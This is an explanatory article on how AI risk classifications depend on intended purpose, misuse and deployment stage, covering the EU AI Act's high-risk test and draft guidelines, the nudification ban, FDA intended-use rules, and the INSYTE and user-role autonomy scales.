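# How AI risk classifications depend on intended use, misuse and deployment stage

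## What is being classified: a system, a use and a moment

AI risk classification means sorting AI systems into categories, called risk classes, or scoring them, according to the harm they could do or how far they act without human involvement. Legislatures, standards bodies, regulators and the companies that build the systems all do this. Each uses a classification scheme, a set of rules for assigning a category or number to a system based on facts about it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has been in force since August 2024 and contains one such scheme. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) shows the scheme as a pyramid with prohibited systems at the top, followed by high-risk systems, systems that carry transparency risks, and systems with little or no risk.

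To assign an AI system a risk class, an assessor has to choose which use of the system to score and at what point in its life to score it. Two competent assessors who choose differently can put identical software in different classes.

A program that edits photographs of people is a good example. EU law has prohibited AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act and sets separate tests for selling and using a system. Selling a system is unlawful if its intended purpose is to make such images. It is also unlawful if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the system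 lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that people observe or report. Using a system is unlawful only if the user's purpose is to make such images.

Suppose a company sells a photo editor to studios that retouch clothing catalogues, and the editor's filters block every attempt by the company's own testers to undress a model. The sale is lawful on the day of release. A catalogue studio then uses the editor lawfully, but a gossip website breaks the ban by getting around the filters to make fake nude pictures of a singer. Two months later, users start sharing a prompt that defeats the filters. If the company has no adequate means of correcting this, the editor can fall under the ban on sale even though its code has not changed. The studio's use remains lawful because, under the regulation's preamble, the ban does not affect lawful uses even where the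 provider's safeguards are missing.

### Why people classify, and what they score

People often classify AI systems to decide who owes which duties. Under the AI Act, the high-risk class brings requirements for both the organisation that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it. A class can also determine how much testing a system gets. No regulator can examine every use of AI, so in the *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, a regulator makes a quick preliminary analysis and fully assesses harms and benefits only if it finds something significant. Access can depend on a class too. For example, a developer may restrict a model to vetted customers because it has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for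 stronger safeguards whatever the intended purpose.

Schemes also differ in what they measure. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) separates schemes that classify systems by risk, or by impact on human values, from schemes that classify them by level of autonomy, meaning a system's capacity to achieve objectives independently of human operational control.

A system's level of autonomy is not a substitute for its risk class, because a system under close human control can still be high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores and ranks job candidates for recruiters, who may review or override the ranking. The tool is high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision and could push down candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk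 AI systems* explains that human involvement has no effect on the high-risk class because it cannot change the purpose and area for which the provider intends the system. On an autonomy scale, however, the recruiters' power to overrule the tool matters a great deal. INSYTE has a scale from 0 to 5 for independence from human intervention, and software that informs or directs a human decision belongs in its low or middle levels.

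A robot vacuum cleaner, by contrast, may work all week unsupervised, but the worst it will ordinarily do is scratch a skirting board.

Autonomy affects risk because people have fewer chances to catch a mistake when a system runs unwatched. The Special Competitive Studies Project mentions minimal human oversight under one of its four likelihood factors. But an assessor who bases a risk class on autonomy level alone will miss the other factors that affect risk. Porter and colleagues warn against misusing the levels this way, by presenting a system as "just" a Level 1 or Level 2 and therefore low-risk.

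### The parties, the uses and the risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from the AI Act's definitions, in *Article 3* of the European Commission's online edition. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

The provider is the organisation or person that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority. In the example above, the software company is the provider, and the catalogue studio and the gossip website are both deployers. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, so someone at home who fakes a picture of a neighbour is not a deployer, though they may well be committing a crime under other law.

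The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies, including its context and conditions, in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose which may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A studio assistant who runs passport photographs through the editor because it is already open and works is misusing it in this sense, even without meaning any harm.

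Deliberate misuse is use by someone who intends to cause harm or break the rules. The Act's list of definitions has no separate entry for it, and in law it overlaps with reasonably foreseeable misuse. The European Union regulation on sexual images, for example, counts foreseeable circumvention of safeguards as reasonably foreseeable misuse, although such circumvention is usually deliberate. The distinction is still useful when assessing a system. An assessor can learn how ordinary users go wrong by watching a sample of them, but people who want to defeat a safeguard change their approach when it stops working, so a sample of their past attempts is a weaker guide to future ones.

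Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards are taken into account, and residual risk is what remains after them. As an invented example, 400 of every 1,000 attempts to undress a person with the photo editor might succeed with the filters off, and 4 of every 1,000 with the filters on. The probability that an attempt succeeds is then 40% for the inherent risk and 0.4% for the residual risk. The severity for a victim is the same in both cases.

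Some schemes score inherent risk, before safeguards are considered, while others score the residual risk that remains after them, and they do not always make clear which they use. For physical injury, the Special Competitive Studies Project scores residual risk. It tells assessors to give a 5 where there are clear risks of harm, for instance because safeguards are minimal or absent, and a 1 where adequate safeguards leave minimal risk. The EU's high-risk class is closer to inherent risk, at least as regards human review, because a system that ranks job applicants stays in that class even if a recruiter checks every ranking. A "low" from one scheme and a "high" from another may therefore reflect different scoring methods rather than a disagreement about the facts.

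### Four places to look

An assessor can examine a system in its intended use or in misuse, either before release or in live operation. Assessments before release rely on documents, code, tests or simulation, while live assessments rely on what the system and its users actually do. An invented example involving the photo editor illustrates each of the four combinations.

| | Before release | In live operation |
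|---|---|---|
| **Intended use** | Testers retouch 500 catalogue photographs and count the spoiled ones. | A studio's records show that the editor lightens dark skin under shop lighting, which the test photographs did not include. |
| **Misuse** | Testers try to make the editor undress people, with the filters on. | Users report a form of words that gets past the filters, and the provider measures how often it works. |

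A good result in one cell is weak evidence about the others. The assessor can't learn anything about the filters from the 500 clean catalogue pictures, or about skin tones from the testers' failure to beat the filters.

Moving from the left column to the right also means relying less on assumptions. The Special Competitive Studies Project acknowledges that assessments before release may have to rely on limited information and hypothetical assumptions. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cautions that risks measured in a laboratory or other controlled environment may differ from those that emerge in real settings, and that deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer did not see. *NIST AI 800-4* (Kahra, Steed and colleagues, 2026) describes measurement after deployment as necessary to confirm that a system works reliably in real-world scenarios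 and to track unforeseen outputs and drift, a gradual change in how the system performs.

The left column is still needed, because some of the harm may already have happened by the time the right column has anything in it.

### The score as a function

All this fits into one expression:

score = *f*(system, use, conditions, evidence)

- The system is a particular version of the software, with whatever safeguards it contains.
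- The use is what somebody does with it, and to what end.
- The conditions are the surroundings: who the users are, how many there are, what other software the system connects to, whether a person checks the output.
- The evidence is what the assessor knows about the other three.

The legal definition of intended purpose combines a system's use with the conditions of that use, but the two can vary separately. For example, a studio and an online shop might both use an AI photo editor to retouch pictures. If a studio employee looks at each picture while the shop's website publishes them automatically, a spoiled picture is far more likely to reach the public from the shop.

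The harm the editor will actually do depends on the system, the use and the conditions. Evidence changes the assessor's estimate of that harm, but it changes the harm itself only if somebody acts on it. A score can therefore change either because the thing being scored has changed or because the assessor has learned more about it.

In an invented example, testers make 300 attempts to get past the editor's filters before release, and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be about 5% (0.99 to the power of 300), so the testers can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1%, not that it is zero. In the first month of live operation, users make 50,000 attempts and 200 succeed, a rate of 0.4%. An assessor who had recorded "no successful misuse" must now raise the score, even though the editor, its users and its surroundings may not have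 changed. If the true rate had been 0.4% all along, 300 attempts would all fail about three times in ten (0.996 to the power of 300 is 0.30), so the test was too small to detect the problem reliably.

In the second month the rate rises to 2%. The provider may have released a new version with weaker filters, which is a change in the system, or users may have begun to share a trick, which is a change in use.

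To tell the two reasons apart, the assessor can rescore the old version for the old use and under the old conditions, but with the new evidence. If the new score is higher than the original, the original was too low. If the scores match, something in the world has changed since. Often both reasons apply. For example, the weakness that the trick exploits may have been in the editor since the first day without the assessor knowing, and many people may only now have started exploiting it.

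The distinction affects what happens next, because weak filters in a new version are a problem with that version, while a test that was too small casts doubt on every other product that passed it.

This kind of reassessment is possible only if someone recorded what the first assessor was looking at. The Special Competitive Studies Project recommends recording the "moment" of an assessment along with the reasons for it, so that a later assessor can account for changes in context. Its framework can apply at three moments: when regulators foresee a new application, when a developer is building or proposing one, and when an existing system has already had a highly consequential impact. At the first moment, there may be no system to test, and the score depends on a forecast of how people would deploy and use it. At the last, the evidence includes harm that has already happened, so the two scores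 have very little in common beyond their scale.

### Which use counts?

The expression leaves open what an assessor should enter for "use", and schemes give three answers.

- The provider's stated use: the EU's high-risk class starts from the intended purpose, as the provider's own materials describe it.
- The deployer's actual use: the ban on using an editor to make sexual images turns on what the deployer is trying to do with it.
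- The worst use that the system could serve: capability thresholds start from what a model would enable somebody to do, whether or not any customer has asked for it.

An AI system's classification can depend on whether an assessor goes by its stated use, its actual use or the capabilities of its underlying model. *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, in CEE Legal Matters, describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its AI assistant, but someone at a customer's office uses it to screen CVs anyway. Judged by its stated use, Copilot is an office assistant, provided that the rest of Microsoft's material is consistent with the prohibition. Judged by its actual use, it is a recruitment tool, and recruitment is one of the EU's high-risk areas. An assessor going by capabilities would largely ignore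 the CVs and consider what the underlying model could do for the most dangerous person able to access it.

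## Establishing the intended purpose and the risk class that follows from it

In the Copilot example, whether the product is high-risk under EU law depends on what Microsoft has written about it. Article 6 of the AI Act sets out the test, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission would apply it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give the final interpretation of the Act. But market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, will start from the Commission's reading, according to Secure Privacy's compliance guide, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

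The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*). According to Secure Privacy, the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. None appears to have come out by early December, so the wording and paragraph numbers given here may change.

The duties attached to the class do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. According to the European Parliament, one reason was that the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance. The first of these standards, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

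An assessor can work through Article 6 as five questions:

1. Is it an AI system?
2. What is its intended purpose?
3. Is it a regulated product or a safety component of one (Annex I), or does its purpose match a listed use (Annex III)?
4. If it matches a listed use, does an exemption under Article 6(3) apply?
5. Does the system profile people, which rules the exemption out?

These questions do not matter if one of the Act's prohibitions covers the system. For instance, software that infers employees' emotions at work is unlawful unless it is used for medical or safety reasons.

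### Is it an AI system?

Under the Act, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission gives the example of a website that advises people which party to vote for. If the site only matches answers from a fixed questionnaire using fixed scores, it is not an AI system, and the high-risk rules do not apply even if many people follow its advice.

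The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a civil society group, opposes suggestions that systems based on older statistical methods (linear and logistic regression) should fall outside Annex III. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the group argues that such systems can still significantly affect fundamental rights in credit scoring, insurance pricing and welfare decisions.

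### What is the intended purpose?

The assessor has to look at everything the provider has written or said about the system. In paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission adds contracts, terms of service and usage policies to the materials that the Act's definition names. An assessor who reads only the terms of service may get the class wrong, because a brochure can promote a use that the terms forbid.

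The provider must determine the system's intended purpose and risk class before placing it on the market or putting it into service. Under paragraphs 77 and 78, the classification depends on the purpose as the provider defines it, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. The classification also does not depend on results. For example, the European Commission treats a chatbot built to persuade voters to support a candidate as high-risk even if it never changes a vote.

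General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because two paragraphs of the draft seem to conflict. In paragraph 10, the European Commission excludes reasonably foreseeable misuse from the intended purpose. Paragraph 12 covers systems that a provider presents as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently limiting their use or excluding high-risk uses. The intended purpose of such a system "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", in particular where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

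It is foreseeable that a manager will ask a general assistant to rank job applicants, but it is unclear whether this is misuse or part of the assistant's intended purpose.

An assessor can reconcile paragraphs 10 and 12 by first using paragraph 12 to determine the limits of the intended purpose, then treating any use outside those limits as misuse under paragraph 10. On this reading, foreseeability affects the risk class only where the provider has not clearly set those limits. If the provider has consistently excluded ranking applicants, the manager who uses the assistant to rank them is misusing it, and the assistant's risk class does not change, however predictable the misuse was.

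Other parts of the draft fit this reading. They describe systems that could be put to a high-risk use their providers do not intend. The European Commission would not class software for comparing tenders as high-risk merely because it could evaluate a self-employed person's offer. It also would not treat a general-purpose chatbot as a tool for influencing elections if the chatbot clearly tells users that it cannot give voting advice.

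The reading only partly resolves the difficulty, because the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider has specified, and a provider that has never mentioned recruitment has not specified it in any ordinary sense. Where the provider is silent, the Commission relies on a presumption, which the Court may or may not accept.

Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, observes that paragraph 12 changes assumptions some people had made about general-purpose assistants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026), for example, reasons that the user of a general-purpose system decides its specific use, and so defines the intended purpose and may take on the provider's obligations.

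The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, wants the Commission to revise paragraph 12. Its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) argues that this paragraph and two related ones "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. BSA wants classification to take contractual limits into account, and it wants a customer who puts a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use to be responsible for the result.

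In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, a member of the Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, replies that this misdescribes the paragraph. He or she argues that a system becomes high-risk because its provider markets it as able to do anything and does not genuinely exclude the high-risk uses, not because of its ability alone. Developers already train models to refuse to give bomb-making instructions, abeldantas reasons, so they can block other uses too.

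The reply is right about what paragraph 12 requires, but the comparison with bombs makes the task look easier than it is. A request to summarise a CV, which is ordinary office work, can differ by a few words from a request to rank ten CVs, which is a high-risk use. BSA therefore has good reason to ask for examples of sufficient limits. Its argument about customers is weaker where the provider has sold the tool for every purpose, because a customer who uses it to rank applicants has not changed the purpose.

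### Is it a regulated product, a safety component or a listed use?

The Annex I route covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and gas appliances. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product's conformity.

Under the European Commission's draft, software is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, as with a program that stops a machine when it detects danger. It is also a safety component if its failure may endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended.

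The Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, which is not a safety function, but the software is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a software fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire. A program that only schedules the heating around the household's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result of a fault would be a cold house or a higher bill.

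The provider therefore has less control over classification under the Annex I route than under the rest of Article 6. It can describe the combustion software as an energy saver throughout the manual, but that doesn't change what happens when the software fails.

According to the European Parliament, the Omnibus agreement narrows what counts as a safety component and leaves AI in machinery to comply only with machinery safety rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI safety components to the machinery regulation. The European Union published the final text on 24 July 2026, two months after the draft guidelines, so an assessor should check borderline cases like the gas appliance against the amended definition.

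Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system that operates in one of these areas is covered only if its purpose matches one of the specific uses listed there. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can formally amend it.

In two of the European Commission's employment examples, the matching software could be much the same, but the classification differs because the tools are for different users. A system that ranks candidates for recruiters is high-risk. A system that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker by comparing them with the jobseeker's skills is outside the listed use, because the jobseeker controls it and it operates outside the employer's selection process.

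A provider cannot avoid a risk class by splitting a system into parts, because under paragraph 75 the Commission assesses several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work through linked actions.

Suppose a recruitment product has three agents. One extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the job description, and the last books interviews for the ten best matches. The extraction and booking agents might each qualify for an exemption if sold alone, but together with the comparison agent they form one high-risk system. A separate tool that books interviews with candidates a recruiter has already chosen could still be exempt.

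### Does an exemption apply?

A system whose purpose matches an Annex III use can still be exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3). There is no equivalent exemption for Annex I. The provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The examples below come from the European Commission's draft guidelines.

| Condition | An example that qualifies | An example that does not |
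|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task. | It checks a lawyer's bar membership number against the official register. | It labels documents as "useful" or "less useful" for the person deciding. |
| It improves the result of a finished human activity. | It polishes the wording of promotion reports that managers have completed. | It checks a human decision and offers a substantially different one. |
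| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. | It audits anonymised hiring decisions for signs of bias. | It infers criteria from past decisions and proposes a new assessment. |
| It performs a task that prepares for an assessment. | It gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions. | It recommends how the officer should decide the case. |

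The Commission reads the conditions for exemption narrowly, in light of the Act's general requirement that an exempt system not materially influence the outcome of a decision. CDT Europe wants this requirement made clearer. According to CADE, it argues that a system that materially influences decisions should remain high-risk even if it appears to meet one of the conditions.

Human involvement can affect the class only at this step. Under paragraph 71, it can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, or that the software only improves work a person has already finished. But a provider cannot obtain the exemption just by requiring someone to approve the output.

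CDT Europe considers some of the draft's examples too generous on this point and wants more emphasis on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The Commission accounts for this bias in places. One of its high-risk examples is a background-check tool whose risk scores heavily influence who advances in recruitment, even though the process formally includes human review.

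The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any judgement or prediction about them.

Profiling can keep a system high-risk even when the people profiled are not the ones the decision is about. In one of the European Commission's examples, a company uses AI to find departures from its past recruitment decisions, a use that could qualify for an exemption. But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, which is profiling, so it stays high-risk.

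A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning before release. The record states the system's intended purpose, the Annex III use it matches and the exemption condition it meets. It also explains why the system meets that condition and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, although Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the Omnibus has simplified the information required.

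### One office assistant, sold three ways

Suppose a company makes an AI assistant that drafts letters, summarises documents and answers questions about any file a user gives it. The company considers three ways of selling the same software.

| Sales material | Contract | Class |
|---|---|---|
| "One assistant for every task in every department." | No mention of high-risk uses. | High-risk |
| The same slogan, with a video of a manager asking for the five best applicants. | Customers may not use the assistant for recruitment or any other Annex III use. | High-risk |
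| Drafting, meeting summaries, interview scheduling and polishing finished staff appraisals. | The same exclusions, which the instructions and advertisements repeat and explain. | Not high-risk, by exemption |

In the first wording, the company presents the assistant as broadly applicable and excludes no uses. Ranking applicants is feasible and easy to foresee, so it falls within the intended purpose under paragraph 12. The Article 6(3) exemption does not apply, because ranking people is neither procedural nor preparatory and will normally involve profiling.

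The second wording fails even though the contract explicitly bans the use. Under paragraph 12, excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning promote that use, as the video does. Removing the video might not solve the problem, because the slogan would still offer the assistant for every task in every department, including personnel.

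The third wording keeps the assistant out of the high-risk class, but the draft lists two of its functions, interview scheduling and polishing promotion reports, as uses that fall within Annex III and qualify for an exemption. The company must therefore document and register the exemption. It must also make sure that the polishing does not change the managers' ratings or conclusions. If the company dropped both functions and kept the exclusions, the assistant would match no listed use and the company would have no exemption to register.

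If a customer's personnel officer asks the assistant to rank forty CVs, the applicants are in the same position under all three wordings, but the system's risk class differs. Under the first two, the officer is using a high-risk system for a purpose that the law attributes to its provider. Under the third, the officer is misusing a system that is not high-risk, and the customer may have taken on a provider's duties by changing the system's purpose.

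abeldantas suggests that a company that wants to keep the first slogan could comply for the high-risk parts, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that blocks the high-risk uses. Paragraph 12 concerns how the provider describes the limits and does not expressly require a technical block. But the company's written exclusion would be easier to believe if the assistant refused to rank applicants.

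### How the FDA infers intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates medical software according to its intended use, but it may consider a wider range of evidence. Software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The FDA's regulation on intended uses (21 CFR 801.4) refers to the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. Their claims and advertising can show that intent, as can the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it.

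A company might label its app for photographing moles a "skin diary" while its sales staff tell dermatologists that it detects melanoma. The FDA can then infer a diagnostic use despite the label. The AI Act would lead to a similar result, because its definition of intended purpose includes promotional statements.

Suppose instead that the staff make no such claim, but the app displays a cancer probability beside each mole and the maker sells it only to skin clinics. Under the US rule, the design and the choice of customers are themselves evidence of intent. The AI Act's definition does not list them separately, so an EU assessor would have to find the purpose in the technical documentation or other material, or argue from paragraph 12 that the maker had not ruled out a foreseeable use.

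Under a 2021 amendment to the US regulation, the FDA cannot conclude that a firm intends an unapproved use solely because the firm knows that health professionals use its authorised device that way. A similar rule for office software would protect a provider that learns its customers are using the product to rank applicants, contrary to its instructions, but not a provider whose salespeople demonstrate how to do it.

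### Should the provider's purpose decide the class?

The main advantage of basing the risk class on intended purpose is that the provider can determine the class before selling the system. High-risk duties include risk management, data governance, testing and human oversight, much of which has to be in place before release. If the class depended on how customers used the system, the provider would learn it only after some of them had started ranking applicants or scoring borrowers.

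Basing the class on intended purpose also keeps it narrow. A rule based on what software can do would cover nearly every general-purpose assistant, including those that people use only to tidy meeting notes. Because the class has the same effect in every EU country, a provider whose system has a clear purpose needs to classify it only once.

The obvious objection is that the provider writes the documents that determine its own duties and also makes the assessment, when careful wording costs it less than compliance. A company can forbid the use of its system for recruitment in every document it publishes and still earn money from customers who ignore the ban. The applicants those customers rank then lose the protections that a high-risk classification would have given them.

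Several checks limit a provider's ability to lower its system's risk class by excluding uses. Paragraph 12 prevents a provider from relying on a disclaimer that its own marketing contradicts, and the failure test for safety components does not depend on the provider's intentions. Market surveillance authorities can examine a classification, order the provider to comply, and impose penalties if it misclassified a system to avoid the rules. A provider that truthfully excludes a use will also lose some customers to products that permit it.

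These checks work less well for systems whose providers place them outside Annex III altogether. Providers must register exempt systems, which gives authorities a record to follow up. A provider that says its assistant matches no listed use has no exemption to register, so the authority has to discover any misclassification through a complaint or its own inquiries.

Stricter checks also make the risk class less predictable. BSA's proposal to give contractual limits more weight would help providers predict the class, but it would also make the class easier to avoid through contract wording. Under paragraph 12, the provider's whole presentation of the system counts, which makes avoidance harder, but a company may struggle to know whether its exclusions are consistent enough. The choice between these approaches hardly matters for a tool that only checks bar membership numbers, but a single sales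 video could decide the class of a general assistant.

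## Scoring autonomy before release

An autonomy score made before release starts from what the provider intends, as the EU's high-risk class does. Porter and colleagues tell INSYTE users to choose the levels that fit a system "as it is intended to be deployed". An assessor has little other evidence then, because nobody has yet used the system for real work. But autonomy depends on human supervision as well as software, and a customer can often change the supervision with one click in a settings menu.

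### Eight scores for one system

INSYTE scores a system's autonomy on eight dimensions, each from 0 to 5. Two describe the system's design, two its functions, two its surroundings and two its independence from people. Most autonomy scales give a system a single level for how far it runs without a human operator. Porter and colleagues object that this combines features that can vary separately.

| Dimension | Level 0 | Level 5 |
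|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Engineers have written every requirement as a rule. | Engineers have set mostly high-level goals. |
| Adaptiveness | The system works only where nothing is uncertain or changes. | It prepares for many foreseen changes, copes with unforeseen ones and improves over time. |
| Breadth of functionality | It does one type of task. | It does variants of many types of task. |
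| Depth of functionality | A task takes one routine step. | A task takes many very complex steps. |
| Environmental diversity | Nothing else is present. | There is no limit to what it may meet. |
| Environmental dynamism | Almost nothing changes while it runs. | Changes are some combination of frequent, fast and large. |
| Independence from intervention | It cannot function without continuous human intervention. | It needs no intervention in any intended setting. |
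| Independence from oversight | Someone watches it constantly. | People check its records only after an accident or incident. |

Underspecification measures how little of a system's behaviour its engineers have spelled out. A program made entirely of IF-THEN rules scores 0. A system that learned mostly from examples labelled by people scores 3, and one that learned mostly from unlabelled data, as large language models do, scores 4.

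The last two dimensions, intervention and oversight, are easy to confuse. Intervention means a person acts, such as by correcting the system or taking over from it, while oversight means a person watches or checks it. A system that rarely needs correcting may still need constant watching, for instance because the law requires it.

The *INSYTE Framework Worksheet*, a free online form, takes the assessor through the eight dimensions in turn. For each one, the assessor reads the level descriptions, picks one of six levels and writes down the reason. The tool then plots the scores on a radar chart, with one spoke for each dimension, and joins them into a shape. An assessor can overlay the shapes for several versions of a system to see where they differ.

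INSYTE gives no dimension more weight than another, and a higher score is not a better one. When an assessor can't decide between two neighbouring levels, Porter and colleagues suggest choosing the higher one to avoid underestimating the risk.

### Would two assessors draw the same shape?

Porter and colleagues evaluated INSYTE with sixteen researchers and practitioners, in rounds of seven and nine. Each participant used the worksheet on an AI system, such as a robotaxi or a medical triage tool, and then answered ten questions. In the first round, four of the seven said the process took "some effort" or less. After Porter and colleagues clarified the level descriptions and added examples, all nine in the second round said the same. Fifteen of the sixteen thought INSYTE could be useful in their work.

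These results concern how easy and useful people found the scheme. The evaluation did not measure whether people scoring the same system would agree, and some participants' comments suggest they might not. Some had trouble choosing between levels 2 and 3. One did not know whether the clinician who uses a decision-support tool counts as part of the system.

Another participant found adaptiveness hard to score because it shows only after a system meets something unexpected in operation. Porter and colleagues reply that the assessor should score how the provider intends the system to operate. An adaptiveness score given before release is therefore a forecast, which they say the assessor can later compare with what happens.

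One of the paper's worked examples, a robot that inspects solar farms, shows how scores can go wrong. The robot's second and third versions do the same job, but the third works without anyone watching in real time. As expected, independence from intervention rises from 3 to 4 and independence from oversight from 1 to 3. Underspecification also rises, from 2 to 3, although the written reason for that score is identical in both versions. The increase must be either a mistake or a judgement that nobody recorded.

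A second example is CLARA, an assistant that phones patients, for example to check for complications after surgery. Its fourth version can also order tests, book scans and prescribe medicine. This version scores 5 for independence from intervention, up from 4 for the earlier versions, but only 1 for independence from oversight, down from 2. In explaining the 5, the scorers mention that a clinician signs off the follow-up tasks where regulation requires it. INSYTE's wording for a 5 is no human intervention at all, so the scorers seem to have treated the sign-off as oversight. Another assessor could reasonably call it an intervention and give a lower score.

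In the third example, software for steering a car through road junctions gets 0 for independence from oversight, partly because it is at an early stage of development and testers have to watch it all the time. That score reflects testing conditions. If the maker means to sell the finished software for use with less supervision, the score should be higher, because assessors are instructed to score the intended deployment.

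### Five roles for the user

A provider can change how much an agent does alone without changing its capabilities. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases a scale on this idea. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and names each level after the user's role. Its running example is a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, with the same model, tools and computer at every level.

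| Level | User's role | What the user controls | What the agent does with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The plan, and every action the agent takes | Suggests searches and summarises reports as the user works |
| 2 | Collaborator | A share of the work, with the power to edit or take over the rest | Reads reports while the user analyses the data |
| 3 | Consultant | Feedback and requests for changes | Does most of the work and asks which literature to explore further |
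| 4 | Approver | Approval of consequential actions, and things the agent lacks, such as passwords | Chooses the data and the report format, then asks for a yes or no |
| 5 | Observer | An emergency off switch | Delivers a finished report |

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

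The separation is useful to providers, who can lower a system's autonomy by adding an approval step without weakening the model. It also makes the level easy to determine from a product's design. But a design shows only what users can do. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that users at level 4 may lose interest and approve everything. An agent whose user does this is effectively working at level 5.

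The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts Feng and colleagues' five roles for regulated settings such as public administration. Its level 5 user monitors the agent and can intervene, whereas the original level 5 user has only an off switch. If a supervisor in a benefits office can correct an agent halfway through a case, the agent would be level 5 on the adapted scale but lower on the original.

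### Testing how much help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues propose checking a developer's claim about an agent's autonomy level with an assisted evaluation, in which a person or another AI agent is available to help the agent with a set of tasks. The testers begin with no help and add more in each round until the agent reaches a pass mark.

Suppose, as an invented example, that testers give an agent 100 office tasks and set the pass mark at 80%.

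1. The agent works alone and completes 62 tasks. It misses the pass mark, so it is not at level 5.
2. The helper approves or rejects the agent's proposals, as a level 4 user would. The agent completes 74 tasks and misses again.
3. The helper also answers questions and gives advice, as a level 3 user would. The agent completes 85 tasks and passes.
4. The testers read the helper's record of what he or she did. It shows consultation but no sharing of the work, so they place the agent at level 3.

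Testers who already expect level 3 can start there. If the agent passes with consultation but fails with approvals alone, they can assign it level 3 after two rounds instead of three.

The result depends heavily on the pass mark. With the same scores, a pass mark of 60% would put the agent at level 5 and one of 70% at level 4. At 90% it would fail even with consultation, and the testers would have to go on to level 2. The result also depends on chance. If an agent completes 85 of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 78% to 92%, so its true rate may be below the pass mark. With 340 successes in 400 tasks, the interval would be about 81.5% to 88.5%, entirely above the pass mark.

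Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy by how it is designed, but this test mostly measures how much help the agent needs. If the developer of the agent above sold it as a level 5 product that takes no advice from anyone, level 5 would correctly describe its design. The test would still correctly put it at level 3, because it needs consultation to reach 80%.

If the developer switches to a better model and the agent then completes 83 tasks alone, its tested level rises from 3 to 5, even though the product may prompt users with exactly the same questions as before. On a scale that treats autonomy as separate from capability, the level should not have changed.

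An agent's design sometimes affects the result. An agent that must wait for approval before every action will do nothing in the first round, when nobody is there to approve. Testers can switch off the approvals for that round, which fits Feng and colleagues' description of it as a test of fully autonomous capabilities, but they would then be testing a version of the agent that nobody sells.

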